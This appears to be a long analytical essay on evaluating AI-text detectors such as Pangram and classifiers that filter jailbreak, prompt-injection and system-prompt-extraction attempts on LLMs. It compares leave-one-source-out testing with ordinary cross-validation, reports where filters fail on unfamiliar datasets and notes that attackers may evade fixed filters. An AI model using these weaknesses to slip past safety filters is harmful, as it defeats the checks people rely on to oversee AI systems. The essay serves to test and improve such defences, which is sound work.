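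After the retraining, RAID no longer tested the detector on unfamiliar generators, because the training data now included texts from RAID's generators. The final rankings show that the detector could learn a new set of LLMs quickly from labelled examples, which is useful to a company that can collect them. The test of generalisation was the detector's recall before retraining, which was poor, and this counts against the claim that the recipe works on any LLM.

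Emi and colleagues answer that hardly anyone writes with such weak LLMs, and that training the detector to catch them caused some false positives, so they left their commercial product less sensitive to these models. This is a sensible choice for a product, but it narrows the claim. They can argue that Pangram generalises to new LLMs that resemble the ones people already use, and the results on Llama 4 fit that claim.

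### From Pangram 3.3 to Pangram 4

*Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the developers' model card, sorts tests in much the same way. It recommends held-out data from the training sources for checking how well the model fits, and "completely held-out sources and domains" for judging generalisation. It warns that public benchmarks "should not be trusted as a current measure once released", because anyone can train on them. The card also reports that Pangram 3.3 missed 0.93% of AI texts in a sample from RAID, the benchmark on which an earlier Pangram detector had struggled. Because RAID is public, that result is, by the card's own standard, little evidence of how well the detector handles new generators.

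The card's tables don't show which datasets are new to the detector, but Pangram did not write the prompts for the texts sampled from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put their own questions to LLMs. The detector missed 1.50% of these texts, compared with 0.00% of AI academic writing and 0.23% of AI creative writing. Answers to questions also differ from essays and stories in length and layout, so the prompts may not fully explain the higher miss rate. In the card, Pangram also lists better recall on the latest LLMs, including GPT 5.4, among its reasons for the update.

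Pangram 4 followed in July 2026. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai et al., 2026) gives a false-positive rate of 0.0041%, about one human document in 24,000, and a miss rate of 0.34%. *Pangram 4 review* (Kharisma, 2026), a blog article from a company that uses the detector, gives further details from the model card. The false-positive rate comes from a million English web documents and the miss rate from about 520,000 texts by 26 LLMs. Misses ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.605% for Grok 4.3, and Pangram found no meaningful link between an LLM's release date and how often the detector missed its texts. Kharisma doesn't report which of the 26 LLMs were new to the detector, and the results would be impressive evidence of generality only if it had not trained on them.

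The AUROC of 0.9916 in the same report must come from a different test or a different score. A detector that catches 99.66% of AI texts while flagging only 0.0041% of human ones has an AUROC of at least 0.9965, because 99.66% of AI texts score above a threshold that nearly every human text falls below.

### What other testers found

Researchers outside the company have tested several versions of Pangram. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago ran the most detailed independent audit, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025). They took 1,992 human passages from six genres and had four LLMs each write a counterpart to every passage. In 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested Pangram 3.3.2 on 495 human passages by 99 authors and 297 texts that three newer LLMs had written from short, plain prompts. Rajendhran and colleagues ran Pangram 4 on public benchmarks. Desai,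 Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested Pangram 4.1 on a larger collection of 24 benchmarks in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. These last two studies are not fully independent, because Jenna Russell is an author of both and of the Pangram 4 report, and Emi is an author of the Pangram 4.1 study.

| Version | Measured by | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed |
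|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram, mid-2025 | Jabarian and Imas | 0 of 1,992 | 1.3% to 2.7%, depending on the LLM |
| Pangram 3.3.2 | Epoch AI | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 |
| Pangram 4 | Glickenhaus and colleagues, for Pangram | 0.0041% | 0.34% |
| Pangram 4 | Rajendhran and colleagues | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Pangram 4.1 | Desai and colleagues | 0 of 9,687 | about 3% |

Jabarian and Imas's figures are for a threshold halfway along Pangram's scale. Every tester found few false positives, but none had enough human texts to check a rate as low as 0.0041%. By the rule of three, no errors in 1,992 passages puts the rate below about 0.15%, and no errors in 9,687 puts it below about 0.03%. Rajendhran and colleagues measured a much higher rate, 0.3%. Some of their "human" texts may have been mislabelled, since Desai and colleagues excluded documents of doubtful origin before counting and found no false positives.

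Pangram 4 missed 2.7% of AI texts on the public benchmarks, about eight times the 0.34% it missed on Pangram's own test set. We would expect such a gap if a detector does best on data made by the people who trained it. But Pangram still caught 97% of AI texts across benchmarks built by many different researchers, which is a strong result and makes it hard to argue that it has merely memorised its makers' datasets.

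Jabarian and Imas's audit is independent of Pangram, but much of its test material resembles Pangram's training data. About half of the human passages are excerpts from novels on Project Gutenberg, and another 300 are Amazon and restaurant reviews. Pangram's makers train on Gutenberg books and millions of reviews. The audit's prompt also gives the LLM a topic and a target length, much as a mirror prompt does. The 192 résumés are a better test of new subject matter, because résumés are not among the domains Pangram's makers list. Pangram ranked every AI résumé above every human one. The audit also tests new generators to some extent, because two of its four LLMs, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, were released only a few months before it came out.

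Epoch AI's prompts were much plainer than mirror prompts (one was "Write a short story about a lost dog"), and Pangram caught every text. It missed 10% of texts when the same LLMs imitated a particular author. Nakajima and Mizuno found an 80% miss rate for Muse-Glimmer, far higher than any in the table. Pangram caught most of GPT-5's rewrites of the same abstracts, so the difference comes from the generator. Good results on many new LLMs did not rule out a very bad result on the next. Jabarian and Imas do not expect their findings to last, and recommend that platforms audit detectors routinely, as regulators stress-test banks.

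### How much credit mining deserves

The later record makes it hard to defend Emi and Spero's 2024 conclusion that mining combined with mirrors was "necessary" to bring a trained detector up to commercial standards. Pangram has changed much more than its hard negatives. For example, The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 is six times larger than its predecessor, which could account for part of its improvement.

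Other detectors now come close to Pangram without repeated rounds of hard-negative mining. Epoch AI ran its test on GPTZero too, which it describes as relying on how predictable the words in a text are. GPTZero also flagged none of the 495 human passages, and it missed two of the 297 plainly prompted AI texts. ProseLens was trained in a single pass through about 842,000 web documents, with no mining rounds. On public benchmarks, it caught 98.9% of AI texts and wrongly flagged 0.7% of human ones. It learned from Pangram's labels, so it may have inherited some of what Pangram learned from hard negatives. Even so, its results suggest that the limit Emi and Spero reached with random data in 2024 depended on their model and data.

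General-purpose LLMs provide a cleaner comparison. Desai and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 4 Carbon one text at a time and asked who had written it. The LLM caught 97% of the AI texts, the same share as Pangram 4.1, and wrongly flagged one human text in 9,687. Nobody had trained it specifically as a detector or shown it Pangram's hard negatives. Mining hard negatives is still a reasonable way to cut a detector's false positives, as the 2024 results show, but by late 2026 it was no longer the only way to build a detector this accurate.

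## The case for testing on sources left out of training

Emi and Spero kept all email out of Pangram's training and then counted how many Enron emails it wrongly flagged. Fomin argues that builders should do the same with each of their sources in turn before calling a classifier robust. A source can be a dataset, a subject area or a generator. In an ordinary random split, every source supplies both training and test examples, so a classifier can pass by learning that anything laid out like an Enron email is harmless. If Enron emails are left out of training, the classifier cannot learn that rule and has to rely on one that carries over from other sources.

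### How the test works

In a leave-one-source-out test, a builder with K sources, D₁ to D_K, trains K classifiers. For each source Dᵢ, the builder trains a new classifier, f₋ᵢ, on all the other sources and measures it on Dᵢ:

scoreᵢ = Metric(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

The metric can be accuracy, recall or AUROC. The builder can report the K scores separately, average them, or pool all the predictions and compute one figure. Every step that learns from data has to be redone from scratch for each left-out source. For example, a builder who mines hard negatives must also remove the left-out source from the mining pool, or its documents will end up back in training.

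Testing on left-out sources is older than LLMs. Afendras and Markatou (2016), in *The out-of-source error in multi-source cross validation-type procedures*, credit a 2013 paper by Geras and Sutton with a formal treatment of cross-validation arranged by source. Fomin's contribution was to apply it to prompt filters, leaving out one dataset at a time, and to measure how much the ordinary test overstates their performance.

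Fomin collected 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. An LLM, in the main experiment Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, processes each prompt, and Fomin records 4,096 of its activations, the numbers the network computes internally, at the end of the user's message. The classifier is a logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1.

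One of the datasets, jayavibhav, has 10,000 prompts, about half of them malicious. Its turn in the test goes as follows:

1. Remove all 10,000 jayavibhav prompts, which leaves 95,034 from the other datasets.
2. Train a new logistic regression on the activations for those 95,034.
3. Score the 10,000 jayavibhav prompts and flag those that score above 0.5.
4. Compare the verdicts with the labels.

With jayavibhav left out of training, the classifier gets 69.1% of that dataset's prompts right, where random guessing would get 50%. When the training data included other prompts from jayavibhav, accuracy on its official test set was 94.5%. Fomin then puts jayavibhav back and removes the next dataset. The test has 17 rounds instead of 18 because Fomin merged the smallest dataset into another that used the same instructions.

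### Results on prompt filters

With ordinary cross-validation, the Llama classifier had an AUROC of 0.996. With datasets left out, it was 0.912. The chance that a random harmless prompt outscores a random malicious one thus rose from 1 in 250 to about 1 in 11. Fomin repeated the comparison with activations from three other LLMs:

| LLM supplying the activations | Cross-validation | Datasets left out |
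|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the rounded figures for the smallest LLM differ by 16.9. The four classifiers score almost the same in cross-validation but differ clearly in the leave-one-source-out test. Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger LLM, had an AUROC of 0.910, no better than the 8B version.

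Pooling the predictions may exaggerate the gap. Each dataset's scores come from a different classifier, so the pooled AUROC compares a malicious prompt scored by one classifier with a harmless prompt scored by another. If the classifiers use the scale from 0 to 1 differently, the pooled figure falls even when each one ranks the prompts in its own dataset well. Accuracy on separate datasets avoids this problem. Six of the datasets have official test sets, which allow a comparison between a classifier that trained on other prompts from the same dataset and one that did not:

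| Dataset | Accuracy, same dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, and deepset's test set has only 116 prompts, so only the small gaps could be due to chance. The Enron row matters most for hard negatives because every Enron email is harmless, so every error is a false positive. The false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4% when the classifier had not trained on Enron emails.

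Results also vary widely around the average, both between similar datasets and between classifiers. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of requests for harmful content, yet the Llama classifier caught 90.8% of one and 42.8% of the other. It caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of instructions hidden in the output of software tools, while the classifier built on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. Good results on most left-out datasets are therefore little help in predicting how a filter will do on a particular new one.

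Fomin's figures may still be slightly too high, because Fomin chose which layer of the network to read for Gemma and the two Qwen models by looking at accuracy on the left-out datasets. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) calls choosing a model by its results on the test domain "oracle" selection, because a builder facing a new domain has no such results. The choice of layer can matter a lot. On Llama, average accuracy with datasets left out ranged from 71.6% to 82.3%, depending on the layer and the position in the prompt. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends using several test domains to limit this effect, since one setting is less likely to suit all of them by luck. Fomin's 17 datasets give some of this protection.

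In a follow-up study, *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) also found weaknesses on left-out datasets. They ran the same kind of test on 13 datasets, comparing each dataset's malicious prompts with a common pool of harmless ones. AUROC on the individual datasets ranged from 0.80 to 0.99. The Llama classifier caught only 4.9% of the attacks in mosscap at a 1% false-positive rate, despite an AUROC of 0.83. Adding a short instruction after each prompt, asking the LLM to classify it, raised average AUROC by up to about four points. Ordinary cross-validation could hardly have shown this gain, because its scores were already above 0.99.

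### Whether the classifiers recognise datasets

Fomin suspected that the classifiers did well in cross-validation by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. To test whether this was possible, Fomin trained a separate classifier to name the dataset. It was right 89.1% of the time using Llama's activations and 96.6% of the time using the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Random guessing would be right 5.6% of the time.

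Six of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless, so for 11 of them the dataset's name is enough to determine the label. This can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points across five datasets with a better mix of labels when Fomin left each one out of training.

Being able to recognise a dataset also doesn't prove that the attack classifier does so. Fomin therefore looked for individual features whose usefulness depended on one dataset. Let wⱼ be the weight of feature j in a classifier trained on everything, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight when dataset i is left out. The feature's retention is its lowest ratio over all the datasets:

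rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

If a feature's weight is 2 in the full classifier and drops to 0.1 when one dataset is left out, its retention is at most 0.05. Nearly all its apparent value came from that dataset. A negative retention means the feature switched from counting towards an attack to counting against one, or the reverse.

Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was 0.5 or less, which made 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features shortcuts. The count would be 7 with a cut-off of 0.3 and 28 with a cut-off of 0.7. Six of the 14 were active much more often on malicious prompts than on harmless ones, so a builder who checked only for that difference would have thought them sound.

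Removing all 14 features barely changed the average AUROC on the left-out datasets with mixed labels, which went from 0.867 to 0.866. This is probably because many features carry the same information. A classifier that can no longer use an email's subject line can still use its greeting or signature. Fomin concludes that the analysis identifies shortcuts but does not show that they cause the gap.

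In a broader intervention, Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguished the datasets. Accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions changed it by 0.02 points. Accuracy on one set of email attacks rose by 21.4 points, but accuracy on InjecAgent fell by 34.4 points. Some of the information that identifies a dataset apparently also helps to identify attacks, so it is hard to remove one without the other. Reweighting the training examples did not close the gap either.

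Two other things could explain part of the gap. The left-out dataset may contain a kind of attack missing from the others, in which case the classifier needed more examples and did not necessarily rely on a shortcut. The datasets may also disagree about what counts as malicious. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026) describes a check for near-identical prompts that appear in several public datasets with conflicting labels. Where labels conflict, no classifier can be right on both datasets, so leaving one out will produce errors that better training could not prevent.

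*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence of shortcuts. The researchers trained similar classifiers on one harmful and one harmless dataset at a time, and the classifiers were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts. They then had an LLM make harmful prompts harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A classifier using Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged about 79% of the altered AdvBench prompts, but only 4% after the LLM reworded the same harmless requests. The classifier had learned AdvBench's phrasing, which was a reliable sign of harm only when the test prompts also came from AdvBench.

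Wang and colleagues' classifiers did much worse on new datasets than Fomin's. Their Llama classifier, trained on a single harmful dataset, caught 41.7% of AdvBench and 29.0% of HarmBench, compared with 90.8% and 42.8% for Fomin's. The two studies differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that training on more sources helps, though much more with some new datasets than others.

### Results on detectors of AI text

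In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in detectors of AI-written text. They added one classification layer to RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, and trained the whole network on each of four benchmarks. IntelLabs contains reviews of scientific papers, FAID contains academic writing, and MAGE and MIRAGE contain many kinds of text.

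The plain RoBERTa detector roughly matched or beat more elaborate ones on held-out data. IntelLabs' own detector, Anchor, caught 63.5% of GPT-4o's reviews at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while RoBERTa caught all of them. RoBERTa also beat the specialised detector on MIRAGE, with an AUROC of 0.963 compared with 0.934, and came slightly behind the best reported results on FAID and MAGE. If a plain model can do this well, a high score on a benchmark's own test set is weak evidence that a detector's special design helps.

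Shen and colleagues then tested each detector on the other three benchmarks. This is stricter than leaving out one source, because each detector had trained on only one. The table gives recall at a 1% false-positive rate, where guessing would catch 1%:

| Trained on | Tested on IntelLabs | Tested on MAGE | Tested on FAID | Tested on MIRAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelLabs | 99.9% | 3.4% | 34.0% | 26.2% |
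| MAGE | 52.9% | 80.1% | 3.8% | 24.2% |
| FAID | 83.2% | 3.5% | 92.4% | 37.5% |
| MIRAGE | 89.1% | 11.9% | 4.2% | 78.4% |

Transfer between two benchmarks can be much weaker in one direction than in the other. The detector trained on FAID caught 37.5% of the AI text in MIRAGE, but the one trained on MIRAGE caught only 4.2% of the AI text in FAID. Every detector found AI text easiest to catch in peer reviews, so a builder who left out only IntelLabs, the peer-review source, would have greatly overestimated how well their detector generalises.

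The detector that transferred best did not have the largest training set. The MIRAGE detector trained on only 1,000 texts (500 human texts and versions of them polished by GPT-3.5), while MAGE has 437,000. Among the detectors that had not trained on a given benchmark, the MIRAGE detector had the highest AUROC each time, though it still did poorly on MAGE. Each AI text in its training set had the same content as a human one, which makes the pairs similar to Emi and Spero's synthetic mirrors and may explain the better transfer. Shen and colleagues did not test that explanation.

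Training on several benchmarks together did not always improve detection on the one left out. The best detector trained on all three benchmarks other than FAID had an AUROC of 0.828 on FAID, while the detector trained on MIRAGE alone had 0.920.

These results are much worse than Pangram's on benchmarks that other researchers had built, so poor transfer is not inevitable. Pangram is a larger detector trained on far more varied data, and none of Shen and colleagues' detectors used mined hard negatives. Their experiments show that a detector can do excellently on held-out data and still transfer very poorly, but not whether mining hard negatives would have prevented this.

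### New subjects and new generators

Training on one benchmark and testing on another changes the subject matter, the generators and the prompts at once. To change only the subject matter, Shen and colleagues used the ten domains in MAGE, which include news summaries, restaurant reviews and answers to questions on Reddit. They trained on nine domains and tested on the tenth, then repeated this for each domain, with the same generators throughout.

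Average AUROC on domains left out of training was 0.934, compared with 0.982 when all ten domains were in training. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell further, from 80.1% to 58.8%. Across the left-out domains, recall ranged from 86.6% on an online debating forum to 27.4% on a set of news articles.

A more serious problem is that the detector gave 3,019 of the 5,000 human texts from the left-out domains (60.4%) a score of at least 0.95, which marks them as almost certainly written by AI. AUROC stayed high because most AI texts scored even closer to 1. But anyone using the detector with a threshold of 0.95 would wrongly accuse most of the human authors of using AI. The 58.8% recall applies only if somebody has raised the threshold to suit the new domain, which requires human texts from that domain.

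Nearly all of the detector's confident mistakes were false positives. Its worst false positives were in a kind of writing missing from its training pool, which is a problem for any builder who relies on mining. Mining the other nine domains would help only if their hard negatives had something in common with the human texts in the tenth. Emi and Spero's email result suggests that this can happen, but Shen and colleagues' result shows how large the problem may be.

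FAID allows a direct comparison between new subjects and new generators. Its training data contains student theses and paper abstracts, with AI text from four LLM families. A detector has to classify each text as human, AI, or a mixture of both. The tests use essays from an English-language exam as the new subject and text from Qwen, Mistral and Gemma as the new generators.

| Test data | Accuracy of RoBERTa | After extra training on similar data |
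|---|---|---|
| Familiar subjects and generators | 93.7% | not tested |
| New generators | 92.7% | not tested |
| New subject | 72.7% | 91.5% |
| New subject and new generators | 67.7% | 88.2% |

The detector's score fell by one point when only the generator was new, and by 21 points when the subject was new. Testing only on generators left out of training would have made the detector look robust. The comparison covers just one new subject and three LLM families, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. Even when only the generator changes, results can vary greatly from one LLM to another.

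How well a detector handles a new subject also depends on the subject it was trained on. *C-ReD* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese text, trained detectors on one of five domains at a time and tested them on all five, without changing the generators. Detectors trained on questions and answers often transferred better than those trained on film reviews, which are more opinionated and have a more distinctive style.

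The last column of the table shows that a detector can recover most of the loss if its maker obtains labelled examples of the new material. Shen and colleagues also tested whether a few examples would be enough. They prepared a version of the MAGE detector to adapt quickly, then gave it ten human and ten AI texts from the left-out domain. Average recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose only from 58.8% to 62.5%, and recall on one domain fell from 66.2% to 48.4%.

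Combining the adapted detector with the original did better, with an average recall of 69.0%. Shen and colleagues' formula gives the original more weight when the original's score is close to 0 or 1. This is an odd choice for a detector that is so often wrong with high confidence, but they picked it because it worked best of several they tried. They appear to have compared the formulas on the same left-out domains they used to report the result, so the improvement may be partly luck. Once a detector has adapted to examples from a domain, its results there no longer show how it would perform on a domain for which it has no examples.

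### Which sources to leave out

A leave-one-source-out test is too easy if a closely related source remains in training. Fomin checked this by leaving out whole categories of dataset. The classifier caught 71.1% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench when Fomin left out one dataset at a time, but only 44.6% when both were left out together. For jailbreaks and for attacks hidden in other data, the share caught fell by only about a percentage point when the whole category was left out. Fomin also found that 10.5% of the prompts had exact copies in another dataset, all of them harmless. Leaving out one dataset does not remove the copies in the others, so the measured accuracy on the harmless datasets is probably a little too high.

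Shen and colleagues' results may include a similar case. Their MAGE detector did better on HC3, an early collection of answers by people and ChatGPT, than on left-out domains within MAGE. Its average recall on HC3 was 89.6% at a 1% false-positive rate. Both collections include answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". This overlap can't explain the whole result, because the detector also caught 97.2% of HC3's AI answers about finance, but HC3 was a less demanding test than its status as a separate benchmark suggests.

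Some tests leave only the positives out of training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a filter for attempts to extract an LLM's hidden instructions. Its developers left out one family of attacks at a time and report an average recall of 99.98% with no false positives. But the harmless prompts for training and testing came from a single pool, so the false-positive rate only measures performance on new prompts from a familiar source. The recall is also hard to interpret, because a filter could achieve it by recognising harmless prompts from that pool and flagging everything else. Fomin's test exposes such a filter because it also leaves out each harmless dataset in turn.

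The choice of test sources can also affect which classifier performs best. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) compared several kinds of prompt-injection detector on different sets of unfamiliar prompts. Detectors built on modern language models did best overall, but a simple detector based on word patterns was unexpectedly competitive on a set that included hard negatives. A builder who tested only on that set could have chosen a different detector than a builder who tested on the others.

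Public datasets also may not resemble the prompts a filter receives in use. Goehausen and Sousa, who run a leave-one-source-out test on every release of their filter, found that its score on one dataset was far below average, which they attribute to the dataset's role-playing format. The average would overstate the filter's performance for users who write mostly role-playing prompts, while the low score would understate it for users who never write them.

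A large number of examples does not compensate for a small number of sources. Fomin gives a confidence interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the AUROC of 0.912, but that interval reflects the 105,000 prompts and not the choice of 17 datasets. If a classifier did well on all 17, and they were a random sample of the sources it would be used on, it could still fail on up to 16% of sources, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. Real collections of datasets are not random samples, so the uncertainty is greater.

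### How accurate and costly the test is

Medical researchers have checked whether leave-one-source-out results predict performance on a new source. In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) gathered about 103,000 recordings of heart activity from five sources, after merging databases that came from the same hospitals. They set one source aside to represent a new hospital and used only the other four to estimate how well a classifier would do there, both with ordinary cross-validation and by leaving out one source at a time. They then measured how well it actually did on the source they had set aside. They repeated this for each source and for four kinds of classifier.

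Ordinary cross-validation overestimated AUROC by 0.04 to 0.11 on average, depending on the kind of classifier. Leave-one-source-out estimates had an average error between −0.03 and 0.004, so they were close to correct or slightly low. This is good evidence for Fomin's position, although it comes from another field and only five sources. Individual estimates were much less reliable. For one kind of classifier, the typical leave-one-source-out error was 0.14 in either direction, compared with 0.16 for ordinary cross-validation. That is still too large an error to reliably predict a classifier's performance at a particular hospital.

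The test's estimate is pessimistic because each classifier in the test trains on one source fewer than the final classifier, which trains on all of them. With 17 sources, leaving one out makes little difference, but with two or three it can remove much of the variety in the training data.

The test also takes K times as much training as a single classifier. Fomin's logistic regressions took minutes each. Shen and colleagues, who had to retrain a whole network each time, ran their transfer experiments with only one random seed. For a detector like Pangram, every round would mean repeating the entire mining loop. A builder who wants to choose settings without looking at the left-out source needs a second test inside the first. With 17 sources, that means training a classifier without each possible pair of them, or 136 more classifiers for every setting. Leaving out only a few carefully chosen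 sources, as Emi and Spero did with email, takes less training, but the choice of sources then matters even more.

The examples in the left-out sources are fixed before the test begins, however many sources the builder leaves out. Nobody rewrites a prompt after seeing that the classifier has flagged it. Fomin therefore warns that a filter with a small gap between its results on the two kinds of test may still be easy for an attacker to evade, and recommends adversarial testing as well.

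## The case that no fixed classifier stays tested

A detector's maker can only hold out of training sources that already exist. Ren and colleagues argue that this limits any test of a fixed classifier, because LLMs, human writing and evaders all change after the test. They compare detection to a game in which one player moves first and the other sees that move before replying. The maker moves first, by publishing a classifier. An evader can respond at once, while the maker needs time to collect and label new examples. Companies that release new LLMs also move after the maker, though they may not be trying to beat the detector.

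If this argument is right, a test result covers only the kinds of material that existed when the test was run. Retraining produces another fixed classifier, whose test results can become outdated in the same way.

### A limit on every detector

Ren and colleagues' simple model has three kinds of text: human text, AI text from before the detector's release, and AI text that has changed since. The detector's maker has labelled examples of only the first two. In use, the detector receives all three in unknown proportions.

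No detector can succeed if the new AI text is indistinguishable from human text. Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart the two are. Let H(S) be the share of human texts that fall in a set S, and G(S) the share of the new AI texts that do. TV is the largest difference between H(S) and G(S) over all possible sets S. It is 0 if the two kinds of text are identically distributed and 1 if they never overlap.

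Now let S be the texts that a detector passes as human. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on human text and its accuracy on AI text, is

½ H(S) + ½ (1 − G(S)) = ½ + ½ (H(S) − G(S)) ≤ ½ (1 + TV)

In the earlier example with the marker M and the trace T, 94.05% of the human texts have neither feature, compared with 9% of the texts by the new generator B. No other set gives a larger difference, so TV is 0.85 and the limit is about 92.5%. Flagging texts with either feature reaches that limit. Flagging on M alone has a balanced accuracy of 54.5%, so the limit doesn't explain why that rule fails on B.

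A new LLM can therefore cause two problems. It can write so much like people that every detector gets worse, or it can write in a detectable way that the current detector has not learned. Retraining can fix only the second problem. Ren and colleagues find that current LLMs mostly cause the second, since detectors trained on an LLM's text still detect that LLM well, even from single sentences. They leave open whether AI and human writing will eventually converge.

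### The release of GPT 5.4

*Introducing Pangram 3.2* (Thai, 2026) announced the new version on 27 February 2026. OpenAI released GPT 5.4 six days later, which created a natural experiment.

Ren and colleagues took 100 scientific abstracts from 2010, too old to contain AI text, and had GPT 5.4 and several older LLMs rewrite each one. Each LLM summarised the abstract, wrote a new one from the summary and checked the grammar. The prompt included no instruction to avoid detection. They sent 600 texts to Pangram in total.

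Pangram 3.2 labelled 34% of the abstracts rewritten by GPT 5.4 as AI-written or AI-assisted and the rest as fully human. It was nearly perfect on the older LLMs and made no mistakes on the human abstracts. With only 100 texts by GPT 5.4, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 44%, but sampling error can't explain so large a drop. Every LLM rewrote the same abstracts with the same prompt, so the change of LLM must have caused the drop.

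Pangram's accuracy on abstracts written by GPT-5.4 rose sharply after an update in May. When it released version 3.3 on 13 May, about ten weeks after GPT-5.4 came out, Pangram (2026) acknowledged that the detector had been classifying some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs as human. The company reported a threefold improvement on GPT-5.5 Pro and more than a fourfold improvement on Claude Opus 4.7. Ren and colleagues ran their second test on version 3.3.2, a bug fix released on 18 May.

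The company had seen no sign of this in its own test. The day after the release, Masrour (2026) reported in *Does Pangram work on GPT-5.4?* that Pangram had labelled 1,135 of 1,141 GPT 5.4 texts (99.5%) as fully AI-generated without having trained on that LLM. The texts covered a variety of uses and came from the company's synthetic data system.

Ren and colleagues don't know why the results differ so much. They suggest that their texts may have been a different length, or that their prompt and subject matter may have been unlike those in Pangram's training data. The teams' different counting rules can't explain the gap, because Ren and colleagues also counted texts labelled "AI-assisted" as detected, which Masrour did not.

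Abstract length is a plausible factor. In a related experiment, GPT 5.5 wrote abstracts of about 100 words, while the other LLMs averaged between 200 and 370. If GPT 5.4's abstracts were similarly short, Pangram had less text to classify. But Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram largely kept its accuracy on passages of under 50 words, and the May update improved detection on these abstracts even though their length had not changed.

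The prompt and the subject matter can't be the whole explanation either, since Pangram caught older LLMs under the same conditions. More likely, GPT 5.4 differed from its predecessors in a way that mattered for scientific abstracts but hardly at all for the company's texts. Pangram has struggled with scientific writing elsewhere too. It missed 80% of the scientific abstracts rewritten by Muse-Glimmer. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports that in Epoch AI's test, Pangram missed 25% of the scientific passages in which an LLM imitated a particular author, while no detector missed more than 5% of the fiction.

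Both figures for GPT 5.4 may be correct for the texts on which they were measured. A company that relied on the 99.5% would still have been wrong about abstracts, and its acknowledgement in May suggests that the problem extended beyond one research team's prompt.

### Smaller detectors and new LLMs

Ren and colleagues also trained their own detectors, which let them control which LLMs each one learned from. They had five LLMs rewrite 2,500 abstracts from 2020 and trained a small language model, DistilBERT, on sentences from one LLM at a time. The detectors nearly always caught more than 89% of sentences by the LLM they had trained on. But a detector trained on Llama 3.3 70B caught only 55% of the sentences by OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

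They repeated the exercise with four LLMs from the RAID benchmark. Llama-chat and MPT-chat are trained for conversation, while GPT-2 and MPT only continue a text. The table shows the share of AI texts that each detector caught:

| Trained on | Tested on GPT-2 | Tested on MPT | Tested on MPT-chat | Tested on Llama-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100% | 97% | 78% | 74% |
| MPT | 85% | 99% | 42% | 47% |
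| MPT-chat | 46% | 66% | 100% | 97% |
| Llama-chat | 55% | 41% | 90% | 100% |

The detectors transferred well between the two chat models and between the two non-chat models, but much less well between chat and non-chat models. The detector trained on MPT missed more than half of MPT-chat's texts, even though MPT-chat is a version of MPT. Further training alone can apparently make an LLM's texts much harder for an existing detector to catch. The exact figures are uncertain, since repeated runs of that comparison gave recall between 24% and 58%.

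Each of these detectors was trained on text from only one LLM, whereas commercial detectors are trained on text from many. The results show that changing the LLM alone can cause a large drop in performance, but not how often this will happen to a detector like Pangram.

### Changes in human writing

Human writing is harder to keep up with than new LLMs. A classifier's maker can generate text from a new LLM in an hour but can't easily get recent text that is certainly human, because anything published since 2022 might contain AI writing. Ren and colleagues report that paying people to write is the only solution they know of, even after talking to prominent companies in the field. Paid writing may differ from what people write for other reasons.

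The lack of verified recent text also makes the problem hard to measure, so the researchers simulated it with older text. They supposed that LLMs had spread just after 2010, leaving no later verified human text for training detectors. They trained a detector on 2,500 human abstracts from 2010 and 2,500 AI ones, then tested it on abstracts from every second year up to 2020. The share of human sentences it wrongly flagged as AI nearly doubled, from 14.1% in 2010 to 26.6% in 2020.

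The detector's false-positive rate was already 14% in the training year, partly because it saw only one sentence at a time. That is far too high for judging individuals. The simulation is better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size in a commercial product.

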